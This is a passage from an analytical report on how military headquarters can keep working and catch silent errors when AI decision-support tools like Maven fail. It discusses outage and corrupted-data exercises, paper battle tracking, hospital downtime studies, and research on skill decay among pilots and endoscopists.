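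The Army's published list of Maven courses doesn't include one on working without the tool either. DVIDS's *MCCoE Maven Smart System training prepares 166th RSG for upcoming missions* lists a two-hour overview for senior leaders, six hours for basic operators and 40 hours for people who build applications, with a ten-day advanced course in preparation. All of them teach people to use Maven or build on it. U.S. Army's *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training* reports that Maven is also being brought into command-and-control education at the Army's staff college. Officers who learn staff work on Maven from the start will have no older way of working to return to. The Army has noticed a similar risk with navigation, and was renewing its emphasis on maps and compasses in December 2026 (Sampson, 2026, *US Army must hone basics of maps, compasses amid tech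 frenzy*).

### How good the evidence is

Blackman's thesis has the most useful numbers on how units perform without their digital systems. He judged that about 20 percent of the artillery units that visited the training centre in fiscal year 2019 were proficient, meaning they switched from automated to manual methods and kept firing. Another 30 percent had brought their manual equipment but could not use it well without help. The remaining half had neither the skill nor the full equipment, and some had left theirs at home because they did not expect to need it or were not comfortable using it.

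These are one officer's judgments. Blackman had spent his career on a howitzer designed without digital systems and writes that he was more comfortable with manual methods, so he may have been quick to see their absence as a failing. He also gives percentages without counts. The centre trains one brigade a month and each brigade has one artillery battalion, so if his "units" were battalions, 20 percent is two or three of them. Still, even if his figures were off by a good deal, most units would be unprepared.

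Leinberger, writing three years earlier, had even less evidence. He wanted to study how artillery battalions performed when an enemy disrupted their satellites and communications, but he found no training-centre report describing such conditions. He instead used ordinary breakdowns from 2014 to 2016 and rated the results red, amber or green by his own judgment. His cases show how units fail when equipment breaks, which is a reasonable guide to what an enemy could cause. They can't show whether exercises help, because none of the units had done the kind of exercise he called for.

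After-action reports, which units write about their own performance, can also come out too late to help the next unit. According to Leinberger's dates, one brigade had trouble with its communications at the National Training Center in California in early 2016 and published its report in August. A second brigade from the same base went to the center in May, three months before the report came out, and had some of the same trouble.

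Together, the two theses are fairly good evidence that artillery units without practice cope badly when their digital systems fail, but neither compares units that had practised with similar units that had not. The artillery school could have made this comparison in 2019 by bringing manual methods back in half its classes and testing everyone before the other half followed.

A proper test would still be feasible. Researchers would randomly assign battalion staffs to train with outages, with corrupted data, or with the tool working normally. All three kinds of training would last equally long, because a staff might improve simply from spending more time together. Some weeks later, every staff would face both an outage and a set of silent errors, and assessors who didn't know how each staff had trained would score its performance.

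The experiment would be difficult to run because it needs many staffs. Suppose staffs ordinarily catch 30 percent of silent errors, and the researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 50 percent. If every error were an independent trial, they would need about 90 errors in each group. But errors given to the same staff are not independent, since one alert sergeant may catch most of them. If each staff meets ten errors and the results within a staff have a moderate correlation of 0.2, each group needs about 26 staffs, or 78 across three groups. A brigade brings six or seven battalion staffs to a training centre, so a centre that trains one brigade a month would need about a year.

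### Whether practice without the tool makes people check it

An announced outage trains staff to work without the tool. It gives them no wrong outputs to find, and the exercise director has already decided for them whether to trust the tool. They could become excellent at using paper maps and still confirm every label the tool produces once it is back on.

An artillery instructor told Sheftick that soldiers who don't understand the firing chart won't understand what the automated system is doing for them. The school's assistant commandant said that manual training had made soldiers and leaders more proficient because they better understood how everything worked together. On this view, someone who can do the task by hand has a rough idea of the right answer and will notice an absurd one.

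The argument is plausible for gunnery, because the computer does a calculation that a trained person can also do. Leinberger reports a case in which plotting by hand could have helped. In November 2015, at a base in Washington state, a howitzer's GPS receiver failed to acquire its satellites properly, and a high-explosive shell landed 2,000 metres from its target. That distance is four centimetres on an ordinary 1:50,000 map, so a soldier who had marked the gun's position by hand would have had a good chance of seeing that the computer put it in the wrong place.

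The same case also shows the limit of the reply, because skill at spotting errors helps only when people check. The fire direction centre already had redundant checks that should have revealed the discrepancy, but its soldiers skipped them. In terms of the earlier rule for checking, manual practice should raise d, the chance that a check catches the error, and may make checking quicker, but it doesn't necessarily make anyone check more often. If the officer who opens one clip in twenty doubles her d from 0.4 to 0.8, the share of errors she catches rises from 2 to 4 percent. If she opened half the clips with her old skill, she would catch 20 percent.

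When d rises, more checks become worth making. An officer who becomes more skilled but keeps her old habits is therefore more complacent than before by the definition used here, even though she catches twice as many errors.

The evidence for the reply is mostly testimony. The artillery instructors were describing their own programme, and the school noticed the benefit to understanding without having set out to measure it. Wang's article gives a small example from the 301st, where two junior soldiers who spent the exercise updating a paper map learned the terrain well enough to help the staff place transport routes. Someone with that knowledge might well object when a tool sends trucks over impassable ground, although Wang doesn't report that either soldier caught an error.

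Laboratory experiments offer indirect and mixed evidence. In the mammogram experiment described earlier, long experience seems to have protected radiologists somewhat against wrong suggestions, but even the very experienced ones rated more than half of the mammograms with such suggestions wrongly. The Berlin experiment on missed faults is less encouraging, because the alertness students gained from it did not extend to false diagnoses. A switched-off tool resembles a false diagnosis even less than a missed fault does, so there is little reason to expect exercises without the tool to prepare people better for false diagnoses.

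The argument is also weaker for AI than for gunnery. A soldier with a chart does the same calculation as the computer, but more slowly. An analyst who identifies vehicles by eye works differently from a computer-vision model, and may not know that the model tends to fail in snow. Practice without the model still helps, because she can judge the picture herself, but it doesn't teach her how the model behaves.

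An outage might even increase reliance on the tool. After six hours of exhausting work on paper, officers may welcome it back and question it less than before. Or they may find that they managed well enough without it and trust it less. A director could easily check by recording how many clips the analysts open in the week before the outage and the week after.

### Corrupting the data instead

In the variant that deals directly with silent errors, the tool keeps running on bad data. The director might shift an artillery battalion's plotted position by two kilometres, delay one feed by 18 hours, or leave a dead feed's last positions on display. As with planted errors, the staff knows this can happen but gets no further warning.

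An exercise that corrupts the tool's input data differs from one that plants single errors in its recommendations, because the fault spreads to everything the tool derives from that data. If the data put a battalion in the wrong place, the map, the ranking of weapons that can reach a target and the written summary all use the wrong position. An officer who compares one screen with another therefore finds nothing wrong. She has to radio the battalion and ask where it is. This exercise should teach staffs to look for a source that doesn't depend on the same data, which an outage exercise teaches only by accident.

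Training plans can easily omit exercises in which the system works normally but gives a wrong answer. Under the artillery school's 2017 guidance for training in target location, as Leinberger quotes it, units should spend 80 percent of their time on digital precision equipment, 10 percent on digital systems in a degraded state and 10 percent on fully manual methods. A unit could follow that split exactly without ever doing such an exercise.

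Scoring has to include false alarms, or a staff could get full marks by doubting everything. Suppose the director corrupts 10 of 200 items and the staff questions 30, including eight of the corrupted ones. The staff has caught 80 percent of the errors, but it has also questioned 22 correct items. In combat, each of those 22 might have delayed a strike or prompted a needless radio call that an enemy could locate. The director should also record how long each error went undetected and what the staff ordered in the meantime, since an error the staff finds after the guns have fired counts as a miss.

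Exercises that corrupt the tool's data need stricter safety rules than those that simulate an outage. Nobody should corrupt positions or targets on a live-fire range, where a shell that lands 2,000 metres off may hit people. The exercise data should be on a separate system, and the control cell should delete it afterwards and check that it is gone, because the 82nd Airborne's leftover fire mission shows the risk of leaving an item in a queue.

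A director with little time could combine the two kinds of failure. After three hours on paper, a staff has its own record of the battle, made without the tool, which it almost never has otherwise. The director could then restore the link with a few positions altered and one completed fire mission still shown as pending, and tell the staff only that the network is back. This would show whether officers compare the screen with their map boards, which would reveal the errors, or trust the screen enough to wipe the boards first.

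## Paper and manual fallbacks in the command post

A staff can compare its screen with its map boards only if somebody has kept the boards current. Updating them is dull and looks pointless while the tool is running. When the tool stops, the staff has to work from whatever the boards show.

### A command post without screens

The usual fallback is the method staffs used before they had computers. A paper map hangs on a board under clear plastic sheets called overlays, with one for friendly units, one for the enemy and perhaps one for minefields and supply routes. Soldiers draw on them in grease pencil. Status boards beside the map list what it can't show, such as working tanks, fuel and casualties. A written log records each message and order with its time. Soldiers call this battle tracking, which means following each unit's location and condition and comparing them with the plan.

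Suppose a tank company radios at 02:40 that it has reached a crossroads with nine working tanks. The radio operator reads the message back and logs it as a numbered entry. A second soldier moves the company's symbol on the overlay, writes 0240 beside it and changes the status board from eleven tanks to nine. The shift officer compares the position with the plan and decides who else needs to know. If the artillery cell is in another vehicle and the radio is jammed, a runner takes a copy of the message there.

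Units report at fixed times and in a fixed order, so the staff notices when a report is missing. *green power for the battlefield*, a post on the soldiers' forum RallyPoint, recommends that every report open with "front line trace and slant", meaning how far forward the troops are and how many combat vehicles still work. The post also recommends planning on the paper map and then copying the plan into the computers, so that a paper version already exists if the computers fail. This is one soldier's advice and has no official standing.

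Official doctrine has sometimes been vaguer. Lindemann, in *When the Screens Go Dark*, cites the Army's 2012 reference manual on command, whose answers to a loss of digital systems include trust, shared understanding and clear orders. He thinks these matter, but that soldiers' skill at their basic tasks matters more and is easier to measure. An article from the Association of the United States Army complains that the 2015 manual for brigades described the duties of staff officers but not how to divide people and networks among command posts, which a 1992 manual had explained. The Army has since issued new manuals on planning and staff organisation, according to the U.S. Army's *New and updated field manuals aid commanders, staffs*. Even with good doctrine, a unit's standing procedures have to name the soldier responsible for manual tracking, including on the night shift.

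### Who keeps the paper current

Often nobody keeps the paper maps and records current, because the same few people would have to do it while also running the computers. The 4th Infantry Division began trying out the Army's new digital command systems in 1994, and the Army Research Institute studied the trial. In a 2002 report quoted by Lindemann, the institute concluded that the division did not have enough people to run digital and paper systems together. One officer explained that he could not staff the intelligence computer inside his vehicle and also send someone outside to change the maps. When Lindemann wrote, about twelve years later, the paper maps that units still put up were often out of date. The higher the headquarters, the less likely it was to have a paper copy of what its subordinate units had reported.

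Smaller command posts make the shortage of people worse. The brigade in the AUSA article replaced most of its eleven tents with vehicles and cut the time it needed to move from 18 hours to under two. The new command post also had fewer seats, and the brigade sent some of the people who had filled them to guard the site, so fewer were available to keep a second map.

Printing the tool's own map at intervals takes the least work. The RallyPoint post suggests doing so every 15 minutes. If an outage is equally likely to start at any moment, the latest printout will then be 7.5 minutes old on average and 15 minutes old at worst. A vehicle moving at 20 km/h would have covered 2.5 km on average, which is five centimetres on a 1:50,000 map, and 5 km at worst. The same post calls for a delay of no more than five minutes, which a 15-minute cycle achieves only a third of the time.

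For a printing interval I and a speed v, the average distance is v × I / 2 and the greatest is v × I. The labour per hour is proportional to 1 / I, so halving the distance doubles the work. If one printout takes a soldier two minutes to print, hang and mark, the choices look like this:

| Printout every | Average age | Average distance at 20 km/h | Greatest distance | Labour per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
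| 30 minutes | 15 minutes | 5 km | 10 km | 4 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 2.5 km | 5 km | 8 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 0.8 km | 1.7 km | 24 minutes |
| 1 minute | 30 seconds | 0.2 km | 0.3 km | 120 minutes |

Printing every minute would occupy two people full time. Printing every five minutes would meet the forum post's limit and take two fifths of one soldier's shift, which a brigade might accept during an attack but resent on a quiet night. Most units are stationary most of the time, so a staff could avoid needless reprinting by printing every 15 minutes and correcting only the moving units by hand in between. It should also write the time on every sheet. An officer who sees that a symbol is ten minutes old can then draw a ring of 3.3 km around it and hold fire inside the ring until the unit answers the radio.

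The averages are optimistic because they count from the moment of printing, when the tool's picture may already have been old. They also assume that outages are random, but an enemy who jams the network will probably do it when vehicles are about to move.

Once the tool has failed, the printout becomes more out of date until voice reports replace it. If units report every half hour, the position of a moving vehicle is on average 15 minutes old and off by 5 km, twice as bad as the printout was when the tool failed. It helps if units also report by place, calling in when they cross lines the staff has drawn across the map beforehand. With lines 3 km apart, the staff knows how far along its route a vehicle is to within 3 km, whatever its speed. Halted units stay off the radio between half-hourly reports, which are still necessary because a unit that has crossed no line may have stopped for fuel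 or caught fire.

### The commander who banned paper maps

One brigade commander in the 4th Infantry Division banned paper maps from his command posts to force leaders and soldiers to use the new digital systems, according to the Army Research Institute's report, which Lindemann quotes. He later credited the ban with much of his unit's success in adopting the systems.

His reasoning has some merit. A staff without enough people for both methods will neglect one of them, and tired people choose the one they already know. If half the staff marks enemy sightings only on the plastic overlay, the digital map will be missing those sightings, which gives the staff another reason to distrust it. When the two maps disagree, someone also has to spend time during the fight finding out which is right.

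Paper systems also fail. *No paper, but the same routines*, a study of two Norwegian hospitals that had given up paper records, quotes a senior doctor who remembered running around at night looking for the old records. He guessed that he used to find them 80 to 90 percent of the time, and that the electronic system, failures included, had cut missing information to a percent or two. His figures are only an impression, but he was right to compare the failures of both systems. A commander who counts the hours when the network is down should also count the hours when the paper overlay is wrong or the log can't be found.

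Paper records go missing one at a time, while an outage makes all digital records unavailable at once, and the doctor's percentages don't account for this difference. A headquarters that can cope with losing track of one company in ten on any given night may not survive losing track of all ten on the night the enemy attacks. The commander's evidence was also limited to adoption in peacetime, and it was his own judgment of his own order. He could probably have gained most of the benefit by banning paper only for the weeks his staff spent learning the system, then bringing back one map and one log. A permanent ban would also have left him with soldiers who had never worked without the system. *Media Framing and Portrayals of Ransomware Impacts on Informatics, Employees, and Patients* cites a survey of surgical residents after a ransomware attack, in which those who were good at digital work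 struggled with the manual methods and senior surgeons had to teach them on the spot.

### What happens when hospitals go to paper

Hospitals are the best-studied civilian counterpart to a command post in an outage. They depend on shared electronic records, they can't close when the records fail, and some publish what went wrong.

In November 2017, a software update in a Swedish county left three emergency departments without their electronic records for 96 hours, about half of them unplanned. All three already wrote vital signs and urgent prescriptions on a paper sheet. To replace the electronic list of patients and what each was waiting for, the trauma centre used a simple digital list on a local network and the rural hospital used a central whiteboard. The community hospital had no replacement. Wretborn, Ekelund and Wilhelms (2019), in *Emergency Department Workload and Crowding During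 a Major Electronic Health Record Breakdown*, compared these days with the days around them. The median stay rose by 76 minutes at the community hospital, from 3 hours 34 minutes to 4 hours 50 minutes. It rose by 19 minutes at the trauma centre and hardly changed at the rural hospital.

The whiteboard may well deserve some credit, but the rural department was also small enough for staff to see most of it at a glance, and the trauma centre had brought in an extra doctor, nurse and assistant nurse. Three departments are too few to separate these causes. The share of staff ratings that put workload in the upper half of a six-point scale also rose during the fallbacks, from 28.5 to 38.4 percent at the trauma centre and from 22.9 to 41 percent at the rural hospital. Staff at the community hospital were too busy to collect ratings. All three hospitals had known about the planned part for more than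 a month, so Wretborn and colleagues suspect that an unprepared hospital would do worse.

One of their figures also suggests how a paper record can go wrong. During the outage, the community hospital's records showed an average of 1.59 patients for each of its 29 beds, or about 46 at a time. With 409 arrivals in 96 hours, that implies a mean stay of nearly eleven hours, although the median was under five. Some patients may have stayed extremely long, or busy staff may have recorded departures late, so that people who had gone home were still counted. A map board can fail in the same way, because units report when they arrive but often don't report when they leave.

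Copying prescriptions onto paper is the other weak point. When the critical-care system at King's College Hospital in London failed without warning, staff moved all prescribing onto paper charts. Mehta, Sloss and colleagues (2019), in *A review of prescribing & administration errors*, later compared the charts of 47 patients with the electronic prescriptions and found 26 medication errors and one missing allergy. Pharmacists had double-checked only some of the charts. A German psychiatric hospital had far fewer errors after a cyberattack in July 2025. Eberlein, Manaridou and colleagues (2026), in *Prescription Errors in a German Psychiatry Institution following a Cyber Attack*, reviewed the records of 250 inpatients over two weekends on paper and the month that followed, and found two minor errors.

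Per patient, the London rate is about 70 times the German one. Much of that gap must come from differences in the patients and in how the two reviews found errors. People in critical care typically receive many drugs whose doses change by the hour. Neither review gives the electronic system's error rate on an ordinary day, so neither shows how much harm the switch to paper did. Together they suggest that such a switch can go smoothly when the work is steady but badly when staff must copy a lot of changing information in a hurry. Conditions in a brigade headquarters during a battle are more like those on the London ward.

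The average effect on patients is milder. *Effects of Electronic Health Record Implementation and Barriers to Adoption and Use*, a review, cites a comparison in which surgical patients exposed to an outage spent 10 percent longer in the operating room, or twelve minutes for a two-hour operation, and 4 percent longer in hospital afterwards. Averages like these don't show how bad the worst cases can be, in a hospital or in a war.

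### Switching over and coming back

A unit normally ranks its means of communication in advance as primary, alternate, contingency and emergency (PACE). This ranking shows the staff what to use next but not when to switch, so each step needs a trigger that a tired sergeant can observe and report. "No position on the map has changed for five minutes while units are moving" is a better trigger than "the network is unreliable", which is a matter of opinion.

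The person named beforehand then orders the switch. *Digital Specimen Tracking- and ISO 15189-Oriented Risk Management in Anatomic Pathology*, a study based on interviews with laboratory experts in Austria, likewise calls for laboratories to make someone explicitly responsible for this decision and to compare the records in a structured way afterwards. Its reasoning also applies to a military staff: copying by hand introduces errors while the electronic checks that would have caught them are switched off.

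When the order comes, the log keeper draws a line across the page and writes the time and the last message the tool delivered. From then on the paper log is the master record, and nobody acts on anything on a screen unless it is also in the log. Every entry gets a number so the staff can later see whether one is missing.

A staff should not rush back to the digital tool after an outage. In the Swedish outage, the records worked intermittently for about 12 hours between the planned downtime and the breakdown. A headquarters that wiped its boards as soon as the tool came back during such a period could end up with neither a manual nor a digital record. It could instead wait until the tool has run for half an hour without a fault before starting to reconcile the two, and keep the paper as the master until it has finished.

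Reconciling the log with the tool should begin with fire missions, because an error there can kill someone. Gun crews hold every mission that arrives from the computer until a soldier has found it in the log and confirmed that nobody has fired it yet. That step would probably have stopped the duplicate mission that the 82nd Airborne's artillery fired in 2015. Friendly positions come next, then the enemy, then supplies. One soldier reads the log entries aloud while another finds each in the tool and ticks it off. At 15 seconds each, sixty entries take 15 minutes. Where the records disagree, the staff has to call the unit rather than trust the later entry, since the tool may have stamped an old position with the time the link came back. The shift officer announces that the tool is the master again only after these checks are finished, and the staff keeps the marked-up overlay in case it has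 to retrace a mistake.

### What to drop

The staff imagined earlier completes 20 target files an hour with the tool and four by hand. If files keep arriving at 20 an hour and the staff takes them in order, the backlog grows by 16 an hour. A file that arrives one hour into the outage then waits four hours, however urgent it is. After three hours, 48 files are unfinished. If files still arrive at 20 an hour once the tool is working again, the backlog never clears. The staff then has to discard some work, and it is better to decide before an outage which work to discard.

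A fallback can have a light load when an outage is scheduled for a quiet time. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* describes a planned 90-minute outage that began at 2 a.m. in a hospital with 1,936 inpatients. Staff issued only 22 orders through a simple emergency program for prescriptions and tests, and each took an average of nearly 19 minutes from issue to completion. That delay was tolerable for so few orders at night, but a brigade that loses its network at the start of an attack would need its fallback at a busy time.

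Medicine also offers a principle for choosing which tasks most need a manual fallback. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 studies of attacks on health care. The results could not be combined into one estimate of harm because the studies measured different things. The groups at risk included patients for whom minutes or hours decide the outcome, such as those with strokes, cardiac arrests and major injuries, and patients who depend on digital systems and can deteriorate fast. The military equivalents of treating the first group are artillery support for troops under attack, evacuation of casualties, and warnings of incoming aircraft and missiles. Planned strikes on targets that will still be there tomorrow can wait, as can most briefings and routine supply returns.

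The list must also name the checks that the staff may not drop. An overloaded team will be tempted to skip the call that confirms where friendly troops are, since a skipped call leaves no visible gap. A commander who has to choose should cut the number of strikes and keep the call. At four files an hour, people have time to look at each one, and a headquarters that drops checks to reach eight loses that advantage.

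### The manual method as a check on the computer

Besides covering outages, paper can catch silent errors if people use it while the tool is working. Field artillery has the clearest example. The shared U.S. Marine Corps and Army manual *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for the Field Artillery Manual Cannon Gunnery* describes the firing chart, a map or gridded sheet on which soldiers plot the guns, targets and observers to measure range and direction. The computer calculates the same two quantities, so a soldier at the chart can measure them for each mission and compare the results.

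The manual and computer answers will never match exactly, because a person with a pin and a ruler is less precise than a computer, so the unit needs a tolerance. Suppose it accepts a difference of 30 metres in range and 3 mils in direction (a mil is 1/6,400 of a circle, so 3 mils is about 30 metres at a distance of 10 km). If differences in range from manual imprecision have a standard deviation of 15 metres, the 30-metre tolerance wrongly stops about one correct mission in 22 and catches a 40-metre computer error three times in four. Tightening it to 15 metres would catch more real errors but would stop nearly one correct mission in three, and the crew would soon learn to accept differences without investigating them. Either tolerance would easily catch a large error, such as the one that sent a shell 2,000 metres off target in Washington state.

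The chart helps only if the gun's position on it comes from a separate fix. If the computer has the wrong position and the soldier at the chart plots the gun there, his range will agree with the computer's almost to the metre and the shell will still land in the wrong place. Similarly, the U.S. Marine Corps manual recommends that two qualified people work out the safety limits for a live-fire range independently, since a second person who copies the first one's starting figures checks only the arithmetic.

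A 1999 change to the manual gives a real example of this kind of silent error. One version of the artillery's computer software had the wrong height of burst for a shell that opens in the air above armoured vehicles and releases two submunitions to search for them. Crews had to correct the computer's answer themselves until the next version arrived. The older of two printed tables for the shell also needed a correction, of between 100 and 300 metres. A crew that checked the computer by hand using the old table without the correction would presumably have found close agreement, because both had the same out-of-date figure, and opened the shell too low.

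A map printed from a decision-support tool is a good fallback during an outage, but it reproduces any silent errors the tool has made. If the tool has labelled a tractor as a rocket launcher, the printout will too, so an officer who compares the two won't find the mistake. An overlay that soldiers draw from voice reports takes more labour and is usually less precise, but it can differ from the screen and so reveal such an error.

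How many of the tool's errors the overlay can reveal depends on where the position reports come from. If half of the tool's errors about friendly positions begin in the vehicles' GPS receivers, and crews read their positions off the same receivers before they call in, the overlay can reveal at most the other half. To catch the GPS errors, someone in the vehicle has to work out its position from a landmark on the map, such as a crossroads or a hilltop. Few headquarters could ask every unit to do this every half hour, but they could ask it of the guns, and of any unit close to a target, before firing.

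## How manual skill fades and how often it must be practised

A soldier has to read a map well to find a vehicle's position from a crossroads or a hilltop, and she may not have done so since basic training. Every paper fallback depends on skills like this. Psychologists have studied for more than a century how fast people lose skills they don't use, though mostly in laboratories and over short periods.

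### How much people forget

In *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998) collected 189 results from 53 articles, removed 11 extreme ones and combined the rest. Each result compares people's performance on a task straight after training with their performance after a period without practice. The loss is expressed in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores spread around the average.

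| Time without practice | Average loss (standard deviations) | Number of results |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | about 0 | 3 |
| 1 to 7 days | 1.01 | 89 |
| 8 to 14 days | 1.52 | 13 |
| 15 to 28 days | 0.93 | 19 |
| 29 to 90 days | 0.65 | 33 |
| 91 to 180 days | 1.39 | 7 |
| 181 to 365 days | 1.03 | 11 |
| More than 365 days | 1.27 | 3 |

Arthur and colleagues write that after more than a year the average person performed at less than 92 percent of their earlier level. The figure seems to be a misdescribed percentile, which would make the loss larger than it sounds. If scores follow a bell curve, a loss of 1.27 standard deviations means that the average person did worse than about 90 percent of people had done straight after training.

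The table combines results from different tasks and studies, so it doesn't show how any one skill fades over time. The smaller loss at 29 to 90 days must reflect those differences, because people don't remember more after two months than after a week. Half of the results come from gaps of a week or less, and only three come from gaps of more than a year.

A much larger review, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), draws on 457 reports about skills that involve some movement. Without practice, people lost half their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months and half their gains in speed after about 13 months. Arthur and colleagues found a similar contrast, with an average loss of 1.00 for accuracy and 0.32 for speed. A staff out of practice may therefore plot units on a paper map almost as fast as before but put more of them in the wrong place, so a commander who only times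 the drill will miss most of the decline.

The US Army Research Institute's 1985 method was meant to predict how well soldiers would retain particular tasks. The user answers ten questions about a task, such as how many steps it has, whether they must follow a fixed order, whether the equipment shows that a step has gone right, and how good the printed instructions are. The answers add up to a score, which a table converts into the share of soldiers likely to be able to do the task after a given time without practice. A commander could use this to estimate how many of the night shift can still run the map board. The method also suggests a cheap remedy, which is to provide a good card listing every step so that soldiers have less to remember. But the method suits tasks that can be broken into steps, and deciding whether a blurred shape is a rocket launcher can't be broken down that way.

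### Why procedures and judgement fade faster

Physical skills last better than mental ones. Arthur and colleagues put the average loss at 0.75 for physical tasks and 1.15 for cognitive ones, across all gaps in practice. One likely reason is that trainees practise constantly while doing a continuous physical task. Someone learning to steer a vehicle makes hundreds of small corrections and sees the result of each immediately, so she learns the skill far beyond basic competence.

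A procedure gives the operator fewer reminders of what to do next. Nothing about a radio set prompts him to write the time on the overlay, and if he leaves that step out, it may cause no trouble until the staff needs the time. Judgement is also harder to maintain because much of the knowledge it depends on goes out of date. An analyst who last identified vehicles by eye a year ago is somewhat out of practice, and the enemy may have changed its camouflage since then.

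The evidence on procedures is more mixed than this explanation suggests. Arthur and colleagues expected people to forget fixed sequences, such as preflight checks, faster than continuous tasks, but found the reverse. They suspected that the comparison was skewed because many more of the continuous tasks were cognitive. A later meta-analysis, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, found more decay in fixed sequences and in tasks that made greater mental demands. The difference between mental and physical tasks is therefore better supported than the difference between fixed sequences and continuous tasks.

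### Airline pilots without the computer

Airline pilots are a closer match for staff officers than people who stop doing a task altogether, because pilots still go to work every day and supervise the machine that does the task. Bainbridge had warned that such supervisors lose the practice they need to take over. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) used a full simulator to test 16 active Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. The researchers switched off different parts of the automation to test flying by hand separately from the thinking that goes with it.

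The pilots' manual flying skills had faded little. Flying the arrival without the autopilot, they strayed from their course in one of 96 assignments. They did worse in the hurried climb after an abandoned landing, when they missed 14 of 64 assigned speeds. Only two said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the display that shows pilots how to steer switched off.

The pilots did much worse at navigation. Casner and colleagues took away the flight management computer, which follows the route and sets up each leg, and had them navigate by radio beacons. All had learned this thoroughly, but none still practised it. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the beacon correctly and 15 reached it, so they remembered how to work the equipment. But they then lost track of where they were and what came next. Seven misplaced the point where they should break off the landing, six failed to fly the published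 heading afterwards, and three went below the minimum height. Only one pilot finished without an error of this kind. A staff officer might similarly remember how to draw every map symbol but not notice that a company's report is twenty minutes late.

Casner and colleagues also disabled the system that warns of instrument errors and tested how pilots handled wrong readings. Pilots who noticed a problem did not always diagnose it in time. When an altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but 12 still strayed from their altitude. The five who never visibly checked the other altimeters, which were working, all strayed. When a blocked sensor made every airspeed reading in the cockpit wrong, 15 pilots followed the readings until the stall warning went off.

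Some pilots may have kept their skills by following what the computer was doing. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about, and those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). With only 16 pilots, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. The result also doesn't show that mind-wandering caused the skill to fade, because weaker navigators may have had less to think about.

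The study also did not test the same pilots earlier, so the evidence for a decline is indirect: their initial training was good and their results were poor. Still, the contrast between the pilots' manual and cognitive skills fits older work. In a 1971 experiment that Casner and colleagues describe, pilots kept most of their ability to control the aircraft after four months without flying but forgot much of the procedures.

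Practice did not always help. Seven pilots said they at least sometimes rehearsed puzzling instrument readings in their airline's refresher training, but they handled the three failures no better than the other pilots. Casner and colleagues suggest that this training may cover only a few familiar failures.

### The endoscopists who did worse without AI

The best-known evidence on how AI affects skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres installed software that marks suspicious growths on the screen. After that, the date of an examination determined whether the software was used, so the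 doctors kept doing some examinations without it.

In the three months before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 percent. In the three months after, the figure was 145 of the 648 patients they examined without it, or 22.4 percent. The fall of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

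There are good reasons to doubt that the doctors had lost skill. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, and the centres filled the free places from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons that age and sex don't capture, or the doctors may have hurried. Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long each doctor spent looking, which would have helped to distinguish between these two explanations. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds seasonal variation as another possible explanation.

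Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of patients, a smaller share than they had found on their own in the autumn. The patients may have changed, or the doctors may have become less careful and the software made up only part of the difference. Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per examination as before.

This was probably not skill decay in the usual sense, which requires a period without practice. These doctors averaged more than 27 years of experience and did about 34 unassisted examinations each in those three months, so they are unlikely to have forgotten what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to such support become less motivated and less focused without it. If they are right, more drill in recognising adenomas would have helped little.

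*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026) found no such fall. This Norwegian trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3 percent of patients before the AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent after its removal. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate went from 31.9 to 39.5 and then 36.3 percent. After adjustment for differences between patients, their last rate was about the same as their first.

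The trial is inconclusive. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is still compatible with a fall from 28 to about 23 percent. The less experienced doctors were learning throughout, which could have hidden a loss, and three of the seven did 25 examinations or fewer in the final phase. Pedersen and colleagues cite another 2026 study, by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline over three years, but they note that learning over time could have hidden a loss there too.

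They also suggest that both results could be true, because the Polish doctors were alternating between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Any loss in Poland may have been a temporary habit of relying on help. Headquarters officers in an outage are more like the Polish doctors, since they were using the tool until recently and expect it back. If the fall in Poland was real, these officers might search least carefully in the first hours, before they get used to working without the tool. An exercise could test this by scoring the first hour of an outage separately from the sixth.

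### The Navy's return to the stars

Sailors used to find their position by measuring the height of the sun or a star above the horizon with a sextant. Satellite navigation made this seem unnecessary. The US Naval Academy dropped its celestial navigation requirement in the late 1990s, and the Navy ended the training altogether in 2006. It brought the subject back for ships' navigators in 2011 and for the academy's students in 2015, and planned to add enlisted sailors in 2016. It did so mainly because it feared that an enemy could jam or hack GPS.

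A star sight is a good fallback because nobody can jam it, although cloud can hide the stars. A practised navigator can use one to fix a ship's position to within a mile or two. That is accurate enough to reveal that a false GPS signal has, without warning, moved the ship ten miles on the chart, but not half a mile. Blackman, the artillery officer who watched units struggle without their digital systems, had also learned to use the stars, sighting on Polaris and Kochab to find direction for the guns.

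The Navy's decision is evidence of its concern about GPS, but little evidence of how well its officers can now use a sextant. The academy restored only a few hours of teaching. A student who learns the theory ashore but never takes a sight at sea has little skill to keep, so practice aboard ship matters more than returning the subject to the timetable.

The interruption also left a gap in officers' training. Someone who graduated in 2000 could have been a senior officer by the time the lessons resumed without ever learning what new graduates were being taught.

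### Skills that officers never had

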